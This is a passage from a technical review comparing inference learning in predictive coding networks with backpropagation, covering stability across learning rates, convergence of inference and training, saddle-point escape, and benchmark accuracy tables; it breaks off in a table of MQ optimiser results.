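One weight change can reverse the effect of another. If the desired output of the small network is −1 instead of 3, BP lowers both weights by $2\alpha$ and the output becomes $(1-2\alpha)^2$, which can't be negative at any learning rate. At a rate of 1, both weights become −1 and the output is 1 again. Lowering the upper weight would have lowered the output if the hidden activity had stayed positive, but the change in the lower weight made that activity negative. IL's hidden target is 0, so its plain update leaves the upper weight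 unchanged and lowers the other by $\alpha$. The output is then $1-\alpha$, which reaches −1 at a rate of 2.

Alonso and colleagues note that functions that replace negative activities with zero prevent a negative overlap. The overlap can still shrink, and they mostly discuss this loss. When the small network's desired output is 3, BP's overlap instead grows from 1 to $1+2\alpha$, and the upper weight change has a larger effect than intended.

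### Where the small network starts to overshoot

With plain updates, BP raises both weights by $2\alpha$, and IL raises the lower one by $\alpha$ and the upper one by $2\alpha$. The outputs become

$$\text{BP: } (1+2\alpha)^2 = 1 + 4\alpha + 4\alpha^2, \qquad \text{IL: } (1+\alpha)(1+2\alpha) = 1 + 3\alpha + 2\alpha^2$$

The terms in $\alpha$ are the separate effects of the two weight changes. The term in $\alpha^2$ appears only because both weights change together, and it is twice as large for BP as for IL. The loss rises if the output passes 5, which happens when $\alpha$ exceeds the thresholds already mentioned, 0.62 for BP and 0.85 for IL.

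IL also takes a shorter step than BP at the same learning rate, so the difference between their thresholds does not reflect interference alone. The step length (the square root of the sum of squared weight changes) is $2.83\alpha$ for BP and $2.24\alpha$ for IL. The table gives each method's threshold as a learning rate and as a step length for the small network, the same network with an upper weight of 10, and the chain of four weights, each equal to 1.

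| Starting weights | BP, learning rate | IL, learning rate | BP, step length | IL, step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| 1, 10 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 1.06 |

IL's advantage is at most 9% when measured by step length. With an upper weight of 10, the advantage disappears, even though IL tolerates a learning rate a hundred times as high. So in these examples, IL's stability comes mostly from shorter steps and little from better coordination between the layers.

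The stability is still useful because a network normally keeps one learning rate while its weights change. BP's threshold varies about thirtyfold over the three rows, compared with less than fourfold for IL. Alonso and colleagues suggest that such tolerance would suit a brain, where neuromodulators can rapidly change how fast synapses adapt.

Depth adds further interactions between weight changes. With four weights, the output contains terms up to $\alpha^4$, and *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (2026) also needs higher-order terms to describe gradient descent in three-layer linear networks. For a chain of $N$ weights of 1, BP's threshold falls roughly as $0.8/N$. This agrees with *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), in which the best learning rate for gradient descent in deep linear networks is inversely proportional to depth. IL's threshold in the same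 chain levels off at about 0.40, because inference divides the error of 2 among all the layers.

### Two theorems about direction

Alonso and colleagues prove a more general result for linear networks that learn from one example at a time. They don't analyse ordinary IL directly but a closed-form approximation, IL-GN, whose targets are partial Gauss-Newton steps:

$$\hat h_n = h_n + \gamma W_n^+(\hat h_{n+1} - h_{n+1}), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

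The matrix $W_n^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W_n$, the nearest thing to an inverse when a matrix has none. In the small network, $\gamma = \tfrac12$ gives a hidden target of 2, the same as IL's. The weights then change by the plain IL rule.

The first theorem states that the weight changes together move the output straight towards the correct answer, at every positive learning rate. It has three conditions in each hidden layer:

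- The target activity is within 90 degrees of the prediction $p_n$.
- The target activity is also within 90 degrees of the feedforward activity $h_n$.
- The product $\hat h_n^T \hat h_n$ is larger than $\hat h_n^T p_n$.

The proof also requires $W_n W_n^+$ to be the identity matrix, so that a layer can produce any activity in the layer above. This condition fails if a layer is narrower than the one above it.

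The second theorem covers BP-GN, a rule that also uses Gauss-Newton targets but changes the weights as BP does, using the feedforward activity both as presynaptic activity and as the baseline for measuring errors. BP-GN is guaranteed to move the output in the right direction only for a limited range of learning rates. Since both rules use Gauss-Newton targets, the difference in their guarantees comes from the rest of the update.

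Both proofs track how each layer's new weights change a correction as it moves up through the network. Each layer multiplies the correction by a factor, which in BP-GN is $1 + \alpha h_n^T e_n$, with $e_n$ measured from the feedforward activity. If $h_n^T e_n$ is negative, a large enough $\alpha$ makes the factor negative, and the layer reverses the correction. In IL-GN, the factor is a fixed positive number plus $\alpha \hat h_n^T e_n$. The third condition is equivalent to $\hat h_n^T e_n$ being positive, so when it holds, no learning rate can reverse the correction.

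The third condition seems to hold less generally than Alonso and colleagues expect. They reason that the target and the prediction have similar sizes, and that the target is more similar to itself than to the prediction. But for a single neuron with positive activity, the condition fails whenever the target is below the prediction, meaning the neuron should become less active. The guarantee for "any" learning rate therefore covers only some corrections. For example, if the desired output of the small network is 0.5, the hidden target is 0.75 and the prediction is 1. IL then moves the output the wrong way at learning rates above 9.3, and BP does so above 4.

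IL still has an advantage when the condition fails. The target equals the feedforward activity plus a change in the same direction as the error, so $\hat h_n^T e_n$ is always greater than $h_n^T e_n$ for the same error. IL-GN is therefore less likely to reverse a correction. In simulations of a small linear network, BP-GN kept the right direction only for a tiny range of learning rates, while IL-GN did so for a much larger range.

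An update in the right direction may still not lower the loss if it moves the output too far. Plain IL overshot in this way when it took the small network's output to 6 at a learning rate of 1. It correctly predicted a hidden activity of 2, but raised the upper weight by 2 when 0.5 would have been enough. Normalised updates prevent this kind of overshoot, which is why they matter for unconditional stability.

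Alonso and colleagues also asked whether weight changes are more effective together than alone. For a linear network with one hidden layer, and under further assumptions about the factors above, they prove that IL-GN's changes are more effective together and BP-GN's are more effective alone. They then counted how often changes were more effective together in small networks trained with plain IL and plain BP. Fewer than half of the changes were, under either method. IL had a larger share than BP only at low learning rates, below 0.1 in linear networks and below 0.4 in nonlinear ones, so the result only weakly supports this effect as an explanation of stability at high rates.

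### Interference that small steps do not remove

Mismatched presynaptic activity only partly explains why BP's updates interfere with one another. The mismatch disappears as the learning rate approaches zero, but Song and colleagues found that the learning rate hardly affects the direction in which an update moves the output. They measure this direction by target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the actual change in the output and the change that would correct it. A value of 1 means that the output moves straight towards the answer. BP's target alignment is always 1 in a network without hidden layers, but it falls as the network gets deeper.

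In one example, a bear expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing. A network that models this has one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs, with all activities and weights starting at 1. The desired outputs are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Backpropagation lowers the weight from the input to the hidden neuron, which weakens the expected smell along with the sound. This would happen even if no other weight changed, so the overlap between old and new activity cannot explain it.

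Under inference learning (IL), the hidden neuron's activity settles at ⅔. This is too low to predict the smell, so an error appears at the smell output, and IL compensates by strengthening the weight from the hidden neuron to that output. For small steps, the target alignment is 0.99 for IL and 0.89 for backpropagation (BP). If one update is large enough to lower the expected sound to 0.65, the expected smell drops to 0.81 under BP but only to 0.93 under IL.

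Oliviers and colleagues derive the effect for deep linear networks of any size. Let $A_n$ be the product of all the weight matrices between layer $n$ and the output, with $A_N$ the identity, and let $r$ be the output error $y - h_N$. For small steps, the output changes by

$$\text{BP: } \alpha\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_nA_n^T\, r\,\left(h_{n-1}^T h_{n-1}\right), \qquad \text{IL: } \alpha\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_nA_n^T S^{-1} r\,\left(\hat h_{n-1}^T h_{n-1}\right)$$

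Each matrix $A_nA_n^T$ can turn the error in a wrong direction, and $S$, the matrix in the equilibrium energy, is the sum of these matrices. If the overlaps $\hat h_{n-1}^T h_{n-1}$ are equal in all layers, the sum cancels $S^{-1}$ and the output moves exactly along $r$. BP lacks this cancellation. In practice the overlaps differ, so IL's alignment is usually below 1. With a common random initialisation that lets activity shrink from layer to layer, alignment became markedly worse in deeper networks.

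Giving each layer its own learning rate of $1/(\hat h_{n-1}^T h_{n-1})$ makes the alignment perfect for a single example. The normalised update is similar but divides by $\hat h_{n-1}^T \hat h_{n-1}$. The two differ because a tiny step leaves the presynaptic activity at its feedforward value, while a full step brings it to its target. Oliviers and colleagues treat their rate, the first of these, as a benchmark because a brain could not easily calculate it.

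All of this concerns interference within one example, and reducing it doesn't necessarily reduce interference between different examples or tasks. In one comparison in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (2026), predictive coding with equally weighted errors produced more interference than BP.

### The learning-rate experiments

Alonso and colleagues tested stability by training networks with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10 at six learning rates. The networks learned from one image at a time for 50,000 steps. The test compared plain BP, plain IL, proximal IL (IL-prox) and, as a control, a hybrid called BP-prox. The table shows final accuracy averaged over five runs, and guessing would give 10%.

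| Learning rate | Plain BP | Plain IL | Hybrid | Proximal IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 35.5% | 41.7% | 38.4% | 35.0% |
| 0.1 | below 12% | 36.3% | 24.0% | 33.5% |
| 1 | below 12% | below 12% | 12.9% | 37.4% |
| 2.5 | below 12% | below 12% | 12.1% | 37.1% |
| 10 | below 12% | below 12% | 12.2% | 37.0% |
| 100 | below 12% | below 12% | below 12% | 37.6% |

Proximal IL learned at every learning rate tested, but plain IL learned at only one more rate than plain BP. The rates 0.01, 0.1 and 1 are so far apart that the highest rate at which plain IL can learn could be anywhere from slightly above plain BP's to almost a hundred times as high. Proximal IL was more stable but not the most accurate, since plain IL at 0.01 was more accurate than proximal IL was at any of the rates.

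The hybrid controls for two features of proximal IL that could produce stability alone. Like proximal IL, it normalises its weight updates and uses the learning rate only to set the output target (soft clamping). But it computes hidden targets from BP's gradients and uses feedforward presynaptic activity. Its collapse shows that normalising and soft clamping are not enough for stability. In the small network with a hard clamp, the hybrid takes both weights to 3 and the output to 9, as in the example at the start.

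The control doesn't separate the effect of IL's targets from that of its presynaptic activity, because the hybrid lacks both. The two effects can be separated in the small network, where a rule with IL's targets and errors but feedforward presynaptic activity would take both weights to 2 and the output to 4. Sharing the error between the layers therefore removes most of the overshoot to 9, and using IL's presynaptic activity, which anticipates the hidden activity, removes the rest.

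The results in the proximal IL column barely change with the rate, which is less surprising than the wide range of rates suggests. At rate $\alpha$, the output target moves a fraction $\alpha s/(1+\alpha s)$ of the way to the correct answer, where $s$ is the squared size of the last hidden layer's activity. If $s$ were 10, this fraction would be 91% at a rate of 1 and 99.9% at a rate of 100, so the four highest rates would test nearly the same algorithm. The tested version also used fixed energy weights in the hidden layers. Alonso and colleagues found that the exact values of these weights mattered little, whereas the scaling at the output was important.

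Step length also complicates this comparison. In separate CIFAR-10 runs tuned for accuracy, the average weight update was 0.081 long for plain BP (learning rate 0.015) and 0.0036 long for plain IL (learning rate 0.01). Per unit of learning rate, IL's steps were about fifteen times shorter, which could by itself explain why IL tolerated a rate ten times as high. Even proximal IL, at a nominal rate of 100, took steps less than a fifth as long as BP's. A fairer test would compare the methods at equal step lengths.

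The same experiment on handwritten digits gave a similar pattern. Proximal IL's accuracy stayed between 89% and 94% at all six learning rates, while plain BP trained only at 0.01. At a rate of 1, plain IL averaged 42% and the hybrid 56%, with standard deviations above 40 points. This spread suggests that some runs learned well while others stayed near chance, so five runs are too few to locate a threshold. Both tests used small, fully connected networks and a single example per update, so they provide little evidence about batch training of large networks.

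Nobody appears to have repeated the CIFAR-10 test since. In their 2023 paper, Alonso and colleagues used batches of 64 and tuned each method's learning rate. One of their results limits the claim that IL is stable. When they combined IL with Adam, which adapts the step size of each weight, the updates in convolutional networks were very small, and raising the learning rate to enlarge them made training unstable.

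Song and colleagues compared the average test error of IL and BP across learning rates in a 15-layer network, but they did so to find the best rate for each method. The closest recent experiment is by Fayyazi and colleagues, who varied the learning rate on handwritten digits and FashionMNIST, with five runs each. They compared ordinary predictive coding, a version that sends the output error directly to every layer, and a version with nudges, but did not include BP. The direct version worked over a slightly narrower range of learning rates but was less sensitive to the settings of the inference phase. The range of usable learning rates therefore depends on how a network carries out inference, not only on whether it uses IL.

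## Whether inference and training converge, and to what

IL runs one minimisation inside another. During inference on each example, the activities have to settle while the weights stay fixed. Over training, the weights have to reach values that solve the task. Inference can converge on every example and training can still fail because the weights stall or drift.

### Inference in a linear network

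Without the nonlinear function $f$, every prediction error is a linear function of the activities. The energy is a sum of squares of such functions, so it is convex, meaning it never curves downwards. It also has no flat direction. When some hidden activities change, the prediction from below for the lowest changed layer stays the same, so that layer's error changes by exactly as much as its activity. The energy therefore curves upwards along every straight line and has a single lowest point, the linear equilibrium.

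*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) gives a formal proof and points out a gap in an earlier proof by Millidge and colleagues, who checked the curvature of each layer separately. Separate checks miss what happens when layers change together. For example, the function $\tfrac12a^2 + 2ab + \tfrac12b^2$ curves upwards in $a$ alone and in $b$ alone, but it curves downwards when $a$ rises and $b$ falls by the same amount.

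Inference can overshoot the energy's lowest point even when there is only one. For inference to settle, the step size must stay below 2 divided by the largest curvature, as with explicit steps on the weights. In the small network (input 1, both weights 1, desired output 3), the curvature is $1 + w^2$, where $w$ is the upper weight. The limit is therefore 1 at the starting weights, but only about 0.02 if $w$ is 10. A step size of 0.1 works until $w$ reaches about 4.4, so inference may settle at the start of training but fail to settle later as the weights grow. In deep networks the energy also becomes much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows inference even at a safe step size.

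### Two resting points in a nonlinear network

With a nonlinear $f$, the energy can have several minima. Let $f$ replace negative activities with zero, and change the lower weight of the small network to −1. The hidden neuron's feedforward activity is then −1, and the energy is

$$F = \tfrac12(\hat h_1 + 1)^2 + \tfrac12\left(3 - f(\hat h_1)\right)^2$$

The energy has a minimum of 4.5 at −1 and a lower one of 4 at 1, and it rises to 5 between them, at 0. Inference starts from the forward pass, at −1, and stays there, because a small change in a silent neuron doesn't affect the output. As a result, neither inference learning nor BP changes either weight. If inference had reached the lower minimum, both weights would have moved in a useful direction.

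Innocenti reports that the curvature of the energy generally appears positive in nonlinear networks too. Such measurements can't establish convexity. In this example the curvature is positive on both sides of zero, 1 to the left and 2 to the right, but the energy has a second minimum, which exists only because of the kink at zero.

### A stability theorem and a counterexample

Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia (2024), in *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks*, offer a general guarantee that the activities converge. They use the energy as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls whenever the system moves and reaches its minimum only at rest. Small disturbances then die out. The theorem has demanding conditions:

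- The activities change continuously, not in steps.
- The function $f$ and its first two derivatives change gradually, which rules out the function in the example above.
- The energy has a unique minimum, and its value there is zero.

An energy of zero means no errors remain, so the network already gives the correct answer. During training, the energy at rest is generally not zero, and in the small network it is 1. Subtracting the resting energy fixes the argument for linear networks, where the minimum is unique. For nonlinear networks, the minimum is only assumed to be unique. This assumption can fail even if $f$ is smooth, since a smooth curve that closely follows the kinked function would also give two minima. Mali and colleagues also assume that the output's part of the energy is zero at only one set of activities. This can't hold with more than one hidden layer, because that part depends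 only on the top hidden layer.

In *(Non-)Convergence Results for Predictive Coding Networks*, Frieder and Lukasiewicz (2022) show that PCNs as used in machine learning are not guaranteed to converge. They prove convergence for any input, in both the prediction and training stages, if the weights and initial values are small enough. Outside that range, they found a small network that can diverge. Its resting point is unstable and surrounded by a closed curve on which the state can circle without settling. This results from a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, in which a stable resting point of a stepwise process becomes unstable, with rotation around it.

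The two results are compatible, largely because one concerns continuous time and the other discrete steps. In continuous time, the small network settles whatever its weights are, but with a fixed step size it settles only if the upper weight is small enough. Pinchetti and colleagues describe practical inference as a discrete system, so Frieder and Lukasiewicz's work is closer to what programmers run.

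Their counterexample may still have little bearing on standard inference. When all layers move downhill at once on one smooth energy, a small displacement from rest can shrink, grow or change sign, but it can't rotate, because the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric. The circling must therefore come from some other feature of the update scheme. In *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?*, Innocenti, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe the paper containing the counterexample as an analysis of variants that approximate BP. Standard inference can still diverge, but by overshooting from side to side, as the small network does at step sizes above 1.

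### The energy that training minimises

Suppose now that inference does settle. The weights then move downhill on the equilibrium energy. Its formula for linear networks, already used above, follows in four steps, with $A_n$ again the product of all the weight matrices between layer $n$ and the output, and $A_N$ the identity:

1. Each activity is its prediction plus its error, so $\hat h_1 = W_0x + e_1$ and $\hat h_2 = W_1W_0x + W_1e_1 + e_2$. Continuing up to the clamped output gives $y = h_N + \sum_n A_ne_n$.
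2. The errors, once the layers above have transformed them, must therefore add up to the feedforward output error $r = y - h_N$. Any errors that do so correspond to some set of hidden activities, and inference finds the ones with the smallest sum of squares.
3. The smallest errors have the form $e_n = A_n^T\lambda$, with the same vector $\lambda$ for every layer. Substituting this into the condition gives $S\lambda = r$, where $S = \sum_n A_nA_n^T$.
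4. The energy is half the sum of the squared errors, which is $\tfrac12\lambda^TS\lambda$. Replacing $\lambda$ with $S^{-1}r$ gives

$$F^* = \tfrac12\,r^TS^{-1}r$$

In the small network, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both 1, so $S = 2$. The output error $r$ is 2, both errors are 1, and the energy is $\tfrac12 \times 4/2 = 1$, as before. The four-weight chain has $S = 4$, errors of 0.5 and an energy of 0.5.

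Innocenti and colleagues derive the formula by treating each layer's error as random noise. $S$ is the covariance that the noise from all layers would produce in the output. IL therefore gives less weight to an output error if noise in the hidden layers could easily have produced it. In linear networks with 2, 5 and 10 hidden layers, the energy they measured after inference matched the formula. The errors in step 3 also give the weight gradient that Oliviers and colleagues use to calculate how the output changes.

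$S$ is never smaller than the identity, so the equilibrium energy is at most BP's loss and is zero only when the loss is zero. If a linear network can fit its training data perfectly, the equilibrium energy and the loss have the same global minima. Nonlinear networks have no such formula for the equilibrium energy.

### Does IL reach critical points of the loss?

Millidge and colleagues claim more broadly that IL, including in nonlinear networks, converges to a critical point of BP's loss, where the slope for every weight is zero. They argue that both phases, inference and the weight update, reduce the output's part of the energy, $\tfrac12\|e_N\|^2$. Inference starts from a forward pass, where this part equals the loss and the hidden errors are zero. As the activities change, the hidden errors grow and counteract further change. With infinitely small steps, inference settles before the output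 part can start to rise. The weight update then reduces the output part further. If both phases keep lowering this quantity, a standard result on expectation-maximisation implies convergence.

Innocenti and colleagues point out that this reasoning is mistaken because the output's part of the energy equals the loss only at the feedforward activities. In the small network with a learning rate of 0.1, inference lowers the output part from 2 to 0.5, and the weight update lowers it to 0.18. The next forward pass resets the hidden activity, and the output part rises to 1.41, which is the new loss. The loss has fallen from 2 to 1.41, but not because each phase lowered the output part. At a learning rate of 1, the loss rises instead, as shown earlier.

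For linear networks, a simpler argument saves part of the claim. Take any hidden layer at the end of inference. Its squared error is

$$\|e_n\|^2 = e_n^T\hat h_n - e_n^TW_{n-1}\hat h_{n-1} = e_{n+1}^TW_n\hat h_n - e_n^TW_{n-1}\hat h_{n-1}$$

The first equality is the definition of the error, and the second uses the balance at rest, $e_n = W_n^Te_{n+1}$. If IL has stopped changing the weights, $e_{n+1}\hat h_n^T$ averages to zero over the data in every layer. Both terms on the right then average to zero, so the squared error does too, which means every hidden error is zero on every example. The targets then equal the feedforward activities, so IL and BP give the same weight changes, and BP's gradient is zero as well. The argument also works if $f$ replaces negative activities with zero, because then $f'(\hat h)\,\hat h = f(\hat h)$.

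If the weights stop changing, they do so at a critical point of the loss, but they may not stop. Zero hidden errors require that $W_{N-1}^Tr = 0$ on every example. If a network has one output and can't fit all its data, its top weights would have to be zero, which would make the network useless.

The earlier pair of examples, with an input of 1 and desired outputs of 2 and 4, is such a case. The small network's best output is 3, with an average loss of 0.5. The equilibrium energy at that output is $0.5/(1+w^2)$, where $w$ is the upper weight. It is 0.25 when the lower weight is 3 and the upper weight is 1, but 0.05 when they are swapped. IL therefore keeps raising the upper weight and lowering the lower one, more and more slowly, while the output stays close to 3. This does not worsen the loss, but it reduces the largest step size at which inference converges.

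A network with two outputs can do worse. In this example, the network has one hidden neuron and its input is 1 or −1. The target for the first output is the input itself, and the target for the second is 2 or −2 at random. The table compares results for two sets of weights, averaged over the four equally likely combinations of input and second target.

| Lower weight | Upper weights | What the network does | Loss | Equilibrium energy |
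|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | Predicts the first output | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 and 3 | Ignores the input | 2.5 | 0.7 |

IL's energy is much lower for the network that has learned nothing. When the output is clamped, the hidden neuron can adjust to the random value and account for most of it, but it can't do this at test time. The slope of the loss is zero here too, so reaching a critical point of the loss guarantees very little. BP could leave this point, whereas IL would keep strengthening the connection to the random output. Both examples are tiny linear networks with noisy answers, and they don't show how often the problem arises in practice. Many classifiers can fit their training data almost perfectly, which removes the conflict.

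The experiments of Millidge and colleagues are consistent with this. When they trained a PCN on a single handwritten digit, the loss went to zero and the norm of BP's gradient fell to about $10^{-16}$, the limit of numerical precision. With 500 digits, the loss and the gradient became small but then stopped falling. They suggest that the learning rate was too large for full convergence or that the network could not fit all the digits. Throughout training on digits, IL's updates stayed clearly different from BP's. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't imply that IL finds the same minimum as BP or approaches it in the same way.

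### The trust-region view

Even if the two methods end at similar solutions, they can take different routes. *Understanding Predictive Coding as an Adaptive Trust-Region Method* describes IL's route by approximating the energy near the feedforward activities. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the hidden activities and $g$ the slope of the loss with respect to them. To second order,

$$F \approx L + g^T\Delta + \tfrac12\Delta^TM\Delta, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad \Delta = -M^{-1}g$$

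The matrix $M$ measures the curvature of the energy as the activities change. Innocenti identifies it with the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly a quantity affects a model's predictions. The first two terms are a straight-line approximation of the loss, and the last sets the trust region, which is narrow where the curvature is high. In the small network, $g = -2$ and $M = 2$, so the hidden neuron moves by 1 to its target of 2.

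This step changes the gradient used to update the weights. In the small network, it halves the slope for the lower weight and leaves the other unchanged. In experiments on linear networks with one hidden neuron, IL's early updates pointed closer to the nearest solution than BP's did. Their direction resembled that of a trust-region Newton method, which calculates the curvature of the loss explicitly. IL gets this effect using only local updates, but it needs the inference phase to do so.

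Unlike the theorem about implicit steps, this account doesn't require batches of one example. But Innocenti acknowledges that it is only a second-order approximation and ignores the network's layered structure. The account is most useful for its prediction that IL should escape saddle points faster than BP, as trust-region methods generally do. Innocenti proved this for linear networks with one hidden neuron. IL also trained faster than BP in chains with up to ten hidden layers, but neither method could train chains with fifteen.

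### Saddle points

A saddle point is a critical point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. It is strict if the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Gradient descent eventually leaves a strict saddle, though this can take a very long time. At a non-strict saddle, the downward direction appears only in third or higher derivatives. The loss is so flat there that SGD can effectively get stuck.

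The point where all weights are zero, the origin, is the standard example. For a small network with three weights and a desired output of 3, the loss and the equilibrium energy near the origin are approximately

$$L \approx 4.5 - 3w_0w_1w_2, \qquad F^* \approx 4.5 - 3w_0w_1w_2 - 4.5w_2^2$$

The saddle at the origin is non-strict for the loss, which has no curvature there, but strict for the energy, which has a curvature of −9 in the top weight. With all three weights at 0.01, BP's slope is about −0.0003 for each weight, while IL's slope for the top weight is about −0.09, about 300 times as steep. The lower weights get almost no extra push at first, but as the top weight grows, the same effect reaches the layer below.

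The extra term comes from $S$. A larger top weight lets the hidden layers absorb more of the output error, which lowers the energy even before the network has learned anything about the input. Innocenti and colleagues calculate the full matrix of second derivatives for linear networks. With more than one hidden layer, its only non-zero block depends on the correct outputs alone. The initial escape from the origin therefore follows the variation in the outputs, whether or not that variation is predictable from the input. In the earlier two-output example, this favours the random output.

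The origin belongs to a larger group, the rank-zero saddles, where the weight matrices multiply to zero and the network gives the same output of zero for every input. At higher-rank saddles, the network has learned some of the patterns in the data but not all of them. Innocenti and colleagues proved that the equilibrium energy is strict at its rank-zero saddles and tested the other cases by experiment:

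| Saddle point | Linear networks | Nonlinear networks |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Proved strict at every depth | Fast escape in experiments |
| Other rank-zero saddles | Proved strict | Fast escape in experiments |
| Higher-rank saddles | Fast escape in experiments | No proof |

The proofs assume that inference has converged exactly. For BP's loss, by contrast, the origin is a strict saddle only in networks with one hidden layer, and it becomes flatter with each added layer. Many other rank-zero saddles of the loss are also non-strict.

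In their experiments near the origin, Innocenti and colleagues started the weights at a scale of 0.005 and trained both methods using plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.001. They used five-layer networks on handwritten digits and FashionMNIST, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. IL escaped the origin much sooner than BP in every case, and its weight gradients did not vanish. They stopped the BP runs before convergence to save computation, so the experiments don't show how long BP would have needed.

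In another test, networks had to reproduce a matrix made of three independent patterns. BP stalled at three saddles in turn, first with no patterns learned, then with one, then with two. When Innocenti and colleagues started IL near each of these saddles, it escaped quickly. They conjecture from this that all saddles of the equilibrium energy are strict, but they have not proved this for the higher-rank ones.

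These experiments started the networks near the saddle at the origin, where BP has the most trouble. Ordinary training starts further from the origin, especially in wide networks. Residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, move the saddle away from the origin, and optimisers such as Adam escape saddles faster than SGD. Innocenti and colleagues therefore expect the largest benefit in deep, narrow networks, provided that they aren't too deep for inference to converge. Stopping inference before it converges still gives some benefit, but a smaller one.

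### Flatter minima

Dividing by $S$ makes the origin easier to leave, but it also slows the final approach to a minimum. Innocenti and colleagues show that, in linear chains, the global minima of the equilibrium energy are flatter than those of the loss. If both weights of the small network are $\sqrt3$, the output is exactly 3 and $S$ is 4. At that point, the curvature in the steepest direction is 6 for the loss and 1.5 for the energy. At the same small learning rate, IL therefore closes the remaining gap four times more slowly than BP. This may explain why IL often slows towards the end of training. Flat minima also have an advantage, because a small disturbance of the weights raises the energy less.

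Mali and colleagues, however, state a theorem that IL converges to a fixed point in fewer weight updates than BP, provided that $f$ and its first three derivatives change gradually. They define faster convergence as a faster approach from nearby starting points. The small network meets the condition on $f$, because its $f$ is linear and therefore smooth, yet near this solution IL converges more slowly than BP at equal learning rates. The theorem therefore can't be true in general without further conditions, such as separate learning rates for the two methods.

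## Learning speed, batch size and retention compared with backpropagation

IL often lowers the loss in fewer weight updates than BP, especially when a network learns from one example at a time. With large batches and long training, plain IL can perform much worse than BP. Its advantage also depends on the shape of the network, the starting weights and the loss function.

### One image at a time and batches of 64

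Alonso and colleagues (2022) compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. In one condition, the network trained on each of the 50,000 training images once and updated its weights after every image. In the other, it trained on 77,000 batches of 64 images, or about 100 passes through the data. They tuned each method's learning rate separately and averaged test accuracy over five runs. The table shows the best average accuracy each method reached, including versions that use the Adam optimiser.

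| Method | Single images, one pass | Batches of 64, about 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BP | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Plain IL | 43.9% | 46.9% |
| Proximal IL, 25 inference steps | 42.1% | 49.8% |
| Proximal IL, 12 inference steps | 43.0% | 46.1% |
| BP with Adam | 42.1% | 56.5% |
| IL with Adam | 40.7% | 54.1% |
| Proximal IL with Adam | 42.8% | 55.6% |

Plain IL led plain BP by 7 percentage points on single images and trailed it by 10 with batches. The two conditions had a similar number of weight updates, but the networks trained with batches also processed about a hundred times as many images. The first column therefore measures early progress, and the second is closer to final accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether IL would still lead after a hundred passes over single images.

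Much of IL's lead on single images disappears when BP uses Adam, leaving plain IL 1.8 points ahead. Adding Adam to IL lowers its accuracy by 3 points on single images but raises it by 7 points with batches. This suggests that plain IL's difficulty with long training comes at least partly from the sizes of its weight changes.

The early lead also depends on the task. After one pass through the training data, one image at a time, plain BP reached 97.1% accuracy on handwritten digits and 85.4% on FashionMNIST, while plain IL reached 96.9% and 85.0%. Proximal IL was slightly ahead for the first few hundred or thousand images, but BP soon caught up. Larger updates can't explain IL's lead on CIFAR-10, since its updates there were much smaller than BP's.

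### Autoencoders

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. Alonso and colleagues trained one with 100 neurons in the middle on single CIFAR-10 images, again for one pass. The reconstruction losses were as follows, with lower values being better:

| Method | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|
| Plain BP | 1,938 |
| BP with Adam | 1,912 |
| Plain IL | 2,004 |
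| Proximal IL, 25 inference steps | 1,878 |
| Proximal IL, 12 inference steps | 1,876 |

Here plain IL performed worst and proximal IL best, so learning from single examples doesn't guarantee every version of IL an advantage. The differences look small as percentages, but the loss, a cross-entropy summed over all pixels, can't reach zero when pixels have intermediate brightness.

In 2023, Alonso and colleagues trained autoencoders with only 20 neurons in the middle layer on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used batches of 64 and sequential inference with six sweeps. Every version of IL reduced the loss faster than BP at first, even BP with Adam. The versions with an optimiser also ended at losses similar to BP's. IL may do well here because an autoencoder has as many outputs as inputs, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten outputs. Alonso and colleagues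 note that a large output layer may make it easier to send errors through the network.

### Why plain IL stalls, and the MQ optimiser

To find out why plain IL stops improving, Alonso and colleagues measured the average weight change in each layer of a network with three hidden layers. The changes were very small, especially in the layers nearest the input. Adam made them larger and more equal across layers. Alonso and colleagues infer that plain IL gets caught in a poor local minimum close to its starting weights. But it could instead be learning very slowly, since the weights would barely move in either case.

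Adam corrects the imbalance but has to store two extra numbers for every weight. The 2023 paper introduces Matrix Update Equalization (MQ), an optimiser that stores only a few numbers per layer. It changes the weights by

$$\Delta W_n = \left(\frac{\alpha_n}{v_n + r} + \alpha_{\min}\right) e_{n+1} f(\hat h_n)^T$$

Here $v_n$ is a slowly moving average of the mean absolute value of the entries in the layer's gradient. The small constant $r$ prevents division by zero, and $\alpha_{\min}$, set to 0.001, keeps learning from nearly stopping in any layer.

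Suppose the typical gradient is 0.01 in an upper layer and 0.0001 in a lower one. Under the plain rule with a single learning rate, the upper weights would change a hundred times as much as the lower ones. MQ divides by $v_n$, which cancels this difference, so apart from the two constants, both layers change by about $\alpha_n$ on average. The direction of each layer's update stays the same, because MQ multiplies the whole matrix by one number.

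Alonso and colleagues tested MQ with sequential inference, using three sweeps and batches of 64. The first two columns give results for fully connected networks, and the last gives results for a convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BP | 84.4% | 56.6% | 23.1% |
| BP with Adam | 84.1% | 56.2% | 25.6% |
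| IL without an optimiser | 82.2% | 54.2% | 13.9% |
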